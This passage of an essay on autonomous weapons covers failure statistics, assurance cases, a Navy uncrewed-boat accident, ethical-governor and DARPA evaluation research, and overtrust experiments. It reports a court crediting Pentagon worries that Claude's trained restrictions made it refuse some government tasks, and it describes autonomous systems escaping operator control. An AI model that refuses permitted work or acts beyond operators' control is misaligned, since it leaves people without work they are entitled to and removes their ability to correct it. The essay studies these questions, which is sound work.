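Weapons may also fail at the same time. An average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that a single munition occasionally goes astray, or that on one day in 1,000 every munition does. A commander can plan for the first, but Scharre is more worried about the second, in which a shared flaw could make many weapons attack friendly forces at once. He expects better testing to reduce this danger but not eliminate it. His analysis assumes a weapon that already works properly in most conditions, so the danger applies to weapons that have passed their tests.

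Strictly, each software update creates a new version of the weapon with no trials behind it. An army that updated its munitions every month and wanted to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 each time would need to run about 100 clean trials a day. Requiring a full set of new trials is too strict for many updates, since a change to the colour of the operator's map should not affect what the munition attacks. Engineers can rerun old trials in simulation and argue that the rest of the software behaves as before. This argument is weaker when they have retrained the part that recognises targets, because a small change in the training data can affect how it classifies objects with no obvious connection to the change.

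### When an accurate recogniser is usually wrong

A weapon can also perform much worse in war than on the range, even if its accuracy stays the same, when targets make up a smaller share of the objects it examines. Suppose a munition's recogniser correctly classifies 99% of targets and 99% of other objects. If it examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets, it correctly identifies 99 targets but also labels 99 of the 9,900 other objects as targets. Half of the objects it labels as targets are therefore something else.

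| Targets among 10,000 objects | Correct "target" calls | False "target" calls | Share of calls that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (1 in 2) | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 100 (1 in 100) | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 (1 in 1,000) | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

If a munition correctly classifies 99% of targets and 99% of other objects, only 1% of its "target" calls will be wrong on a test range where half the objects are targets. Over a district where the radars it targets are rare, most of those calls could be wrong, even though the munition is still 99% accurate. A commander therefore needs to know its error rates on both targets and other objects, and has to estimate how common targets are where he plans to use it. The enemy has some control over how common they are, because he can move his radars away and leave decoys behind.

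The recogniser can be improved, but demonstrating the improvement takes many trials. If 1 object in 100 is a target and only 1% of the recogniser's "target" calls are to be wrong, it can mistake no more than about 1 in 10,000 of the other objects for targets. By the earlier formula, showing this would take about 30,000 non-targets in a row without a mistake. That may be practical with recorded images, which are cheap, but the testers would again have to ask whether the images resembled the district.

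It is easier to change where the munition is sent. The 99% recogniser might be quite acceptable if the munition were used against a known battery of radars on an uninhabited island. This is a statistical reason for the limits on use that Simpson and Müller wanted on moral grounds.

### What defence testers propose

David Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs research centres for the US government, starts from the position that testing alone cannot produce trust. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), he calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions: it dependably does its job well when used correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable when used correctly, and the people it is meant to work with dependably use it correctly.

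Testers can easily overlook the last condition. Tate cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in ordinary practice. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. The crew in a weapons trial also know they are in a trial, so a good result may partly reflect the extra care they took.

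Tate compares machine learning to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear. He therefore focuses on the officials who authorise a system, and calls the system *assured* when they have enough justified confidence in it to permit its use in specified contexts. How much confidence they need depends on the benefits and the risks.

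Developers justify that confidence with an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments that the system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. One claim might be that when the munition flies over a certain stretch of sea for up to two hours, it will attack something other than a military radar on fewer than one in 1,000 flights. Developers would support this with trial results, an analysis of the sensor and evidence about how tired crews behave. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can then say which part they doubt. An official who learns that all the trials took place in calm weather can refuse permission to use the munition in storms without rejecting it altogether.

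An assurance case does not create evidence that testers lack. Tate accepts that for the foreseeable future, armed forces must either field systems of unknown trustworthiness or limit themselves to what they can support with evidence. He thinks existing methods can handle this problem, and says developers are close to having systems whose use is limited by how well people can assess them rather than by how trustworthy they are. His confidence in existing methods is plausible for the munition at sea, but nobody may be able to supply the missing evidence for a weapon used in a town with an enemy in it.

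He also describes fielding as a series of decisions, each with its own assurance case. The evidence that justifies letting a system onto a test range differs from the evidence that justifies certifying it for service. An army could continue in the same way after certification, allowing the munition first over open sea, then over empty coast, and near towns only much later, if at all. Each stage would reveal faults while the stakes were fairly low. But 3,000 flights at sea without a fault would be little evidence of how the munition would behave near a bread queue, so the army would need new evidence at each stage.

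Both the American directive and the British rulebook call for monitoring in service, but it detects rare failures slowly. If the munition's failure rate doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, there would still be a 37% chance of no failures in the next 500 attacks. The army may also miss a failure if nobody visits the site of the strike.

Limits on use help even when the failure rate is uncertain, because they restrict the harm a failure can do. Scharre measures this by a system's damage potential, the harm it could cause before a person can correct it. A munition with one warhead and twenty minutes of fuel has a lower damage potential than a machine that can keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. Testers can be fairly sure how much fuel and ammunition each one carries, even though they cannot rule out a failure in either.

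### An accident on the way to a test

On 23 June 2025, during a US Navy trial of uncrewed boats in California, one capsized the support boat that was towing it out of the harbour. The support boat's captain ended up in the water, was rescued and declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the uncrewed boat's engine, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had caused it.

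Katrina Manson gives more detail in her book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The crews were supposed to leave the autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea, but an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. It sped off, changed speed repeatedly and crossed back and forth in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the autonomous boat, which then turned back towards him for reasons that Manson says remain unclear. Another captain steered his own vessel into its path.

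A rule to keep 80 metres away from everything makes sense on the open sea, but it became dangerous when combined with a rope, a harbour and a mistaken message. This is the sort of interaction Scharre had in mind. The accident happened before the boats reached the place where the planned test was to begin, so someone who counted only completed test runs might have left it out.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that another boat had stalled during a separate test the month after the first accident, and that a second boat had run into it and vaulted over its deck while officials tried to fix a software glitch. An unnamed person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. Manson's account of the first accident puts more weight on the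 operator's mistake. The two accounts are compatible, since a well-designed system should not allow one accidental message to remove a safety lock.

We cannot estimate from these accidents how often such boats fail, because the reports omit the number of successful runs. The boats were also unarmed, but the trials did expose a fault before anyone had put explosives on board. The makers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. These changes should prevent this accident from happening again, but they give little assurance about other combinations that nobody has thought of.

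### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's answer

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told the Pentagon that Claude was too unpredictable for autonomous weapons. Anthropic had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024 under terms that excluded such weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

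*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the company's reasons. Amodei, its chief executive, allowed that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but said that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that supplying the systems for this use would put American troops and civilians at risk. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and said it had not accepted. In remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast, he said AI models had a "basic unpredictability" that nobody had solved in a technical sense.

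So far this argument is about predictive trust, and a better model could in principle resolve the problem. Amodei added that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement of professional troops, which is closer to Simpson's objection. He did not give a failure rate in the statement or say what rate would be low enough. His argument also concerns general-purpose models like Claude, so it does not show that a munition with a simple radar detector is unreliable.

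The Pentagon mostly addressed who should decide how the military uses the model. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the request for all lawful uses "common-sense" and said that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. This is a serious point, because a general cannot plan around a supplier's opinion of each mission, but it leaves open whether the model is reliable enough.

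Parnell also said that the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026). This is less reassuring than it appears, because the decision to launch any autonomous weapon already involves people. Anthropic replied that the contract language it had received made almost no progress on preventing such use.

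On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then made its own argument about unpredictability. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Claude's behaviour might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the military would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

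In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Deployed models do not change on their own, and Anthropic must train a complete replacement to update one. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it for operational use, comparing its answers to realistic prompts with earlier baselines and with human answers. Lin noted that the government had not explained in the record why these tests would miss drift or hidden biases. The tests could still miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. But if a model does not change, its test results still apply as long as conditions also stay the same.

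A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, in a separate case about a designation under a different law. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the two judges in the majority cited restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when expected. The third judge objected that Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on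 18 November, and no decision was known by early December.

Anthropic feared that a weapon running on Claude would attack when it should not. The Pentagon feared that a system running on Claude would fail to attack when it should, and the appeals court accepted that concern. Both are failures of predictability, and testers would have to measure them separately because engineers can often reduce one by accepting more of the other. For example, a munition that never fires would pass any trial that counts only wrongful attacks.

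## Whether right conduct can be built in and checked

Testers can count wrongful attacks only after someone has defined which attacks are wrong. For a munition that ought to spare schools, engineers can write that definition as rules, and testers can check whether the munition follows them. A commander who wanted to trust the munition as he trusts his lieutenant would also want evidence that it judges well in cases the rules don't cover. He would need some way to tell such judgement from a long list of rules, because the two may produce the same behaviour on a test range. Nobody has shown that a machine has the good character Simpson asks for, so the practical question is how far other evidence can replace proof of good character.

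### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe an early attempt to build the rules in. Their "ethical governor" takes its name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it checks each strike the robot proposes in this order:

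1. Somebody must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need.
2. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. If it hasn't, it can manoeuvre for a better look.
3. The strike must not break any active prohibition from the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement.
4. The rules of engagement must positively require the strike.
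5. The governor estimates the civilian harm from different weapons, firing patterns and release points, and looks for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm. If even that combination is disproportionate, the robot holds fire.

When a prohibition blocks a strike, the governor reports which one it was and the robot makes a new plan.

Arkin and colleagues tried this in simulation. A drone authorised to attack enemy troops inside set zones detected a group of them at a funeral. Its ordinary software attacks any enemy it recognises, so it ordered a strike. The governor blocked the strike because it had a rule against attacks near cultural landmarks and classified the cemetery as one.

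The same design would spare the school if its rules mentioned schools and the munition identified the building as one. No rule mentions the bread queue, so only the estimate of civilian harm could protect the people in it. That estimate can be used only if someone has decided beforehand how many civilian deaths are acceptable in destroying a radar, and the law doesn't specify a number.

The funeral test is fair evidence that the governor follows its rules when the robot describes the scene correctly. Arkin and colleagues assumed that the robot would do so. They acknowledged that machines at the time could not identify targets accurately enough in most situations, though they expected machines to surpass people eventually.

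They also added a variable called "guilt", which rises when a strike does more harm than the robot predicted and gradually disables its weapons, starting with the most destructive. In one simulated mission, a bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building when the robot had expected no harm. Its guilt rose to 57.75, on a scale where 100 disables everything:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

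The two deaths counted for one point each. The 50 points were for civilian deaths beyond what the mission allowed, the 25 were for excessive damage to buildings, and the 0.75 reflected the mission's importance. If the mission had allowed for two deaths, they would have added only 1.5 points. Arkin and colleagues stress that the weights are arbitrary placeholders and that the robot feels nothing. Taking away a robot's bombs after a bad mistake is sensible whatever one calls it, but it comes too late for the first victims. A loitering munition has only one warhead, so there would be no later strikes to restrict.

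They admit that the design has no direct way to represent compassion. But they contend that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war shows compassion, because those laws already contain much of it.

### Measuring ethical difficulty

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since paid for ways to check the conduct of systems that other people build. DARPA's *ASIMOV* describes a programme to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready a given system is to perform it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* reports that the programme lasts 24 months and compares its purpose with that of the Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from the 1970s that engineers still use widely.

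*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), which DARPA funded, presents a detailed design and some first results. The paper does not name the ASIMOV programme, but several of the researchers work for Kitware and Duality Robotics, and Duality AI (2025) announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV.

REBAR starts from the principles that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It breaks these down into 135 things that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. Each has a difficulty of up to 100. In the sample table for detecting vehicles, difficulty rises with rain, fog, altitude and the number of hours from midday. The easiest of these conditions sets the difficulty of the whole run, so finding a vehicle in thick fog but no rain counts as a difficulty of only 10. This is cautious, because the drone might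 have missed the vehicle if the rain had been as bad as the fog.

The way REBAR combines results is less cautious. It scores each run by the lowest difficulty among the measures passed. In a worked example, a drone passes three measures with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, so it scores 30. On the next run it fails the easiest measure, and its score rises to 50. A separate confidence figure falls from 100% to about two-thirds to reflect the failure, but an official who looked only at the average score of 40 across the two runs would not see it.

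Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, in 215 set-ups. It was good at classifying enemies and bystanders, and usually accomplished its mission. But it scored badly on refraining from marking targets near bystanders, even in easy conditions. They concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be present.

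This is close to the case of the radar beside the school, and it shows that a machine can recognise bystanders without taking them into account. That is less surprising given that none of the conditions Diller and colleagues list for engaging a target (detection confidence, several viewing angles and consistent labels) concerns bystanders. The result is still valuable because a count of completed missions would have missed the problem. It shows that testers can catch a system breaking a stated rule, at least in simulation. Diller and colleagues note that simulation cannot measure some things that matter, including how well the hardware resists an enemy's tampering.

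In that sample table, REBAR's measure of ethical difficulty is how hard it is to see. Users can write other tables, but they would first have to define what makes a moral choice hard and give it a number. ASIMOV also treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the programme, but adherence does not ensure right conduct if that intent is wrong. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which concerns language models that advise on military decisions, argues that such benchmarks are necessary but cannot settle questions of moral responsibility or lawful action.

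### The girl with the radio

Some choices are hard even when soldiers can see the situation clearly. Freethink's *Should war robots have “license to kill?”* describes an Army Ranger sniper team that Paul Scharre once led on a mountaintop on the Afghanistan-Pakistan border. A farmer spotted the team early in the morning, and the soldiers expected fighters to come. Instead, a little girl herding goats walked around their position and reported it to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not consider shooting her.

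The law might have allowed it. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, the rule sets no minimum age, and guiding fighters to a target may well count. If a robot with Arkin's governor had been on the mountain and had correctly identified her as an enemy lookout, no prohibition in the law of war would clearly have blocked the strike. Her life would then have depended on whether the person who wrote the rules of engagement had thought of child lookouts. In a speech reported by Pulse, Scharre asked how anyone would design a robot to know what is right as well as what is legal, or begin to write such rules in advance.

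Adding a rule against attacking children would have saved her. But soldiers might also spare an old man with the same radio, or a terrified farmer whom the Taliban had forced to carry it, and they might shoot a sixteen-year-old boy who was firing at them. A longer list of rules would still cover only the cases somebody had thought of.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses Scharre's story to ask what an autonomous weapon would have to know. She says an ethical weapon would need at least to understand its situation, know right from wrong and act accordingly. Most of her chapter is about what it takes to know a fact. On the traditional account, a soldier knows that someone is a civilian if it is true, he believes it and he has good grounds for believing it. If he believes it because he saw Médecins Sans Frontières helping her, he may be right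 by luck, because the organisation also helps fighters.

Devitt also discusses a stricter condition from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which she calls tracking. A person knows something only if their method would have given a different answer had it been false. Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank whose data feed shows civilians in front of a target. An enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence there really are civilians there. The soldier's belief is true, and she has good grounds for it because the feed has always been reliable. But she doesn't know the civilians are there, because she would have believed it even if they weren't.

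This condition is hard to meet in the girl's case. A robot that labelled anyone with a radio near the team as a lookout would have been right about her, but it would also have mislabelled a girl who was talking to her brother about the goats. To know that she was a lookout, it would need evidence that depended on what she said and who was listening. It would also have to detect when its own sources had become too poor to act on. Devitt suggests that a drone which normally confirms targets in several ways might have to withdraw if it lost every source except its camera.

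Yet a robot that met all these conditions would have had a stronger legal case for shooting her. The soldiers presumably took her being a child as a reason not to kill her, however much danger she put them in. Their restraint did not depend on doubt about what she was doing. Devitt lists knowing right from wrong as a requirement, but she aims to give an account of knowledge that others can combine with an ethical one. Engineers can therefore learn a good deal from her analysis about when a machine may act on a rule, but much less about how it could recognise that a permitted act would be wrong.

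### When soldiers misjudge

Human judgement does not always protect children. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, attributed about half of all civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, in an area with daily attacks on coalition troops, somebody mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons, so compassion for children could not protect them.

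In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009, when he was with his Ranger platoon in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

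He thinks AI might have helped that day by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. But he concludes that machines should inform the decision to kill, not make it, at least in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. In his view, a machine only compares its inputs with statistical patterns, while soldiers infer intentions and weigh context.

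Ramos's story supports using machines as a check. It gives less support to the claim that a person must make the final decision, because a person made this one, with experienced men and several sources of information, and was wrong. Ramos could reply that a machine with the same inputs might have made the same mistake. That is likely enough, but it would only show that the two are equally fallible. The better evidence for his view is that he took responsibility at once. This gave his men a reason to keep trusting him, which no munition could have given them.

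Ramos's mistake also differs from the choice Scharre's team faced, because he made a factual error about who was where. More accurate sensors could prevent many such errors without making a machine any more merciful. So evidence of human error lowers the standard a machine must meet in identifying people, but does not show that it can judge when to spare someone it has identified correctly. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges nearly every critique of these weapons for relying on the fact that they are not human, including the claim that machines cannot obey the law because they lack understanding and compassion. His challenge is fair in the case of the girls with the sickles.

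C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel, tries to accommodate both kinds of case in *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge. He grants that only people can feel mercy and so choose not to kill when killing is permissible. But he argues that a state can still show respect for people by using more precise machines, on the principle that a policy acts for a person's sake if it sometimes benefits her and never disadvantages her. The girls with the sickles might benefit from such a policy, but the girl with the radio might die because of it. Pfaff could answer that, before anyone knows which girl will be where, the machines lower the risk to all of them. Whether they do depends on how often soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill, which is rarely recorded.

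### Matching a machine to a trusted person

Engineers might copy the priorities of somebody whose judgement people already trust, instead of writing rules for every case. DARPA's In the Moment programme takes this approach. When DARPA (2022) announced it, the programme's manager, Matt Turek, said that conventional AI evaluation requires agreed right answers, so it is no use for difficult decisions that have none. The programme has mostly studied medical triage, where medics decide whom to treat first, rather than the use of weapons.

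In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), each scenario has some background, a question and several possible answers, which the researchers labelled as showing a high or low level of a trait such as fairness or risk aversion. The software succeeds if it picks the answer that fits the level they have set. *ALIGN* (2025) gives the example of a thief and the person who tried to stop him, both injured, the thief more seriously. The software chose to treat the thief first when no trait was set, but chose the other person when "moral desert" was set high, citing his greater moral merit.

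The software can therefore act on either set of values, and closely matching a person's choices does not show which set is right. In war, the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which medics treat the wounded. If the thief were a captured soldier, software that copied a medic who treated deserving patients first would match that medic well but break the law.

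In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured four traits in 64 American military medical staff: how far each person favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, favoured their own unit, protected their own safety, and searched for more casualties instead of staying with the present ones. Software adjusted to these traits matched its targets better than unadjusted software on all four.

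Participants also trusted software more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so resemblance accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in their ratings. Resemblance mattered more in a direct choice. Participants who had to delegate to either the adjusted or the unadjusted software chose the adjusted one in 85% of decisions.

Britain has tried the same methods. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes trials that the Ministry of Defence's laboratory ran at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Medics reviewed decisions they believed another medic had made, and learned only afterwards that an AI had made them. This separates their opinion of the decisions from their opinion of machines, but it cannot show whether they would delegate to something they knew was a machine. The laboratory's March 2026 account gives no results.

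In the Moment comes closer to judgement than the governor, because nobody writes a rule for each case. But the researchers choose the traits in advance, and the scenarios mostly test those traits. A profile of a Ranger's attitudes to risk and to his own unit might not predict that he would spare a child who was reporting his position. The ratings also come from the medics who would delegate, not from the casualties. The families near the radar would gain little from a munition that matched its commander's priorities if he cared nothing for them.

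The programme is nonetheless moving towards less supervision. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase began in April 2025 and covers delegation with no human in the loop, as well as cybersecurity decisions.

### Telling judgement from a longer list

Suppose a robot on the mountain had held its fire. It might have had a rule about children, copied a merciful sergeant, or worked out for itself that killing the girl would be wrong. An observer could not tell which from that alone. Testers could narrow the possibilities by changing one thing at a time, such as replacing the girl with the old man. If the robot shot him, it would probably have been following a rule about age. If it spared him too, it might have understood the situation or had a broader rule.

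People face the same problem in judging one another, as Lord pointed out about soldiers' character. But we learn less from a few good decisions by a machine than from a few by a person because, as Danks warned, the machine may not think as we do.

Asking the machine for its reasons does not solve the problem. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The prepared replies paired each possible decision with each of two competing values, so the same advice could come with either justification. When choosing whom to consult, participants most often (40% of the time) picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. So people care about reasons as well as decisions. But the researchers had assigned those reasons, which shows how easily software can attach an appealing justification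 to any decision. Participants also became more cautious as the stakes rose, rejecting all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about whom to let act for them.

Engineers could also look inside the machine. In *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems*, a report for the US Air Force, Atkinson (2015) tried to connect people's idea of benevolence with measurable internal states of a machine. He mapped part of the idea onto such states, but found them too difficult to measure with the understanding of the time. REBAR, more modestly, logs what the drone recognised as well as what it did, so testers can tell whether it missed the bystanders or saw them and marked the target anyway. However, a drone that behaves well could still be following a rule.

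For some purposes the difference may not matter. If independent examiners kept writing new cases in secret and the munition kept passing, a commander would have good reason to expect it to pass others of the same kind. This would be a prediction, with the usual problems of sample size and changing conditions, but it could stand in for normative trust in the settings the examiners had covered. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a compatible result by formal argument. Someone willing to hand over *any* decision to an agent must defer completely to its expectations if they share the same values, and if their values differ, the match must still be almost perfect. Delegating a limited range of problems requires much less, and a capable agent with somewhat different values can be the better choice. A commander could accept a munition on those terms for radars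 at sea, but on the mountain he would be relying on the examiners to have thought of someone like the girl.

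## Whether people rely on machines too much or too little

A commander who accepts a munition for use against radars at sea has to keep his reliance within that limit. The test results will do little good if he sends the munition over a town because it has never failed, or leaves it in its crate because he dislikes the idea of it. People over-trust a system when they rely on it more than its performance warrants, and under-trust it when they rely on it less. Calibration is how closely their reliance matches the system's performance in the conditions at hand.

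### How both mistakes cost lives

Suppose an air-defence system warns its crew of incoming missiles, but sometimes mistakes a friendly aircraft for one. Each missile that gets through kills five people. Each friendly aircraft has two people on board, and the crew hits whatever it fires at.

| Out of 100 warnings | Deaths if the crew always fires | Deaths if the crew never fires |
|---|---|---|
| 90 missiles, 10 friendly aircraft | 20 | 450 |
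| 10 missiles, 90 friendly aircraft | 180 | 50 |

A crew that ignores the warnings loses 430 more lives than one that obeys them in the first war, but 130 fewer in the second. The software may be identical in both wars, since a busier sky is enough to change the mix of warnings. A crew that learned to trust the system in the first war would therefore trust it too much in the second.

A crew can also get the overall amount of reliance right and still rely on the system at the wrong moments. If 20 of 100 missile warnings are really friendly aircraft and the crew ignores 20 warnings at random, on average it will ignore 16 real missiles and 4 friendly aircraft. To do better, it needs a way to tell which warnings to doubt, such as a view of the wider airspace or knowledge of what the software tends to misidentify.

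Calibration also varies by task. A commander may know almost exactly how often his munition finds radars but greatly overestimate how often it would avoid hitting a school.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people give way to a machine. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and say how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

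The researchers did not tell participants whether they had been right. Before participants began, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. They explained that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so that nobody could treat never firing as the safe choice.

The robot introduced itself as able to process such images, though fallible. It did not actually process them, and it disagreed in half of the rounds regardless of the right answer.

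| | Students, in person | US adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The reversal rates count wrong first answers as well as right ones. If the students' first answers were as accurate in rounds with disagreement as in other rounds, these averages imply that they abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the online group gives about 70% and 62%. The online estimate deserves less confidence because it seems to conflict with Holbrook and colleagues' finding that people in both experiments were less likely to abandon a correct answer.

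In rounds where the robot disagreed with participants, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among the students and 24 in the online group. People almost never changed their answers when it agreed, so the loss over all rounds was about half as large. That is still a large loss from advice that contained no information. The robot's agreement was also uninformative, yet it raised participants' confidence by about 16 points out of 100.

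Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. The students followed a life-sized robot in the room about as readily as the same robot projected on a screen. Each online participant worked with one of three virtual machines. When the machine disagreed, participants reversed 67.9% of their answers if it had a humanlike face and gestures, 68.9% if it was a plain device that talked in the same way, and 65.1% if it only displayed its verdict as text during the task. An army that replaced humanlike robots with plain machines would therefore do very little to reduce overreliance.

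This was over-trust by definition, because random advice deserves no reliance. But the participants were less foolish than they appear, because it is usually sensible to defer to someone who seems more capable. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

The participants did have one clue that something was wrong. Suppose that a person is right with probability *p* and a robot with probability *q*, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree with probability

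*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

This equals one half only if *p* or *q* is one half, which means that at least one of the two is doing no better than chance. A student who knew that he was right 72% of the time could have concluded that the robot was guessing, but the student did not know his own score and might have concluded that he was the one guessing. The evidence was also weak, since a robot as accurate as the student would have disagreed with him in about five of the twelve rounds, and this one disagreed in six.

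Holbrook and colleagues also found that participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy". Bad advice to kill was therefore somewhat less persuasive than bad advice to spare, which is better for civilians than the reverse.

It is hard to say how soldiers would behave. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task bears no resemblance to real military threat detection, and they want further studies with people who have relevant expertise. Participants said they took the task seriously, but knew that nobody would die. Real consequences might make people more careful, or the stress might make them rely on the machine more. The robot also served as a decision-support system, since a person decided on each strike. With an autonomous weapon, the comparable moment comes before launch, when an officer decides whether to believe what others have told him about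 the weapon.

### When a little knowledge increases reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is worth following. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) proposed that people who know nothing about AI would be averse to it, those who know a little would show automation bias because they overestimate both their own understanding and the machine's abilities, and those who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should.

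Horowitz and Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults, a thousand each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still going through testing and training.

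They scored each respondent's familiarity with AI, factual knowledge of it and experience using it, and combined the three scores into an index. The table gives the estimated chance that a respondent changed an answer after advice from the AI.

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
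| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Reliance rises and then falls on every measure, as the theory predicted. The curve is least certain at its right-hand end, because few respondents scored near it. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 1, and only 25 of more than 9,000 answered both knowledge questions completely correctly.

Changing an answer also doesn't necessarily show that someone relied too much on the machine, since its advice was often right. The fall to 16% could mean that well-informed people ignored good advice. Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence from respondents who did badly during practice. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the changes that affected whether an answer was right corrected a mistake. The share was nearly 70% among those with more background. So knowledge seems to have helped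 these people judge when to follow the machine, which is what calibration requires.

These rates include rounds in which the advice matched the respondent's answer and gave no reason to change it, so they are not comparable with the much higher rates in the drone experiments.

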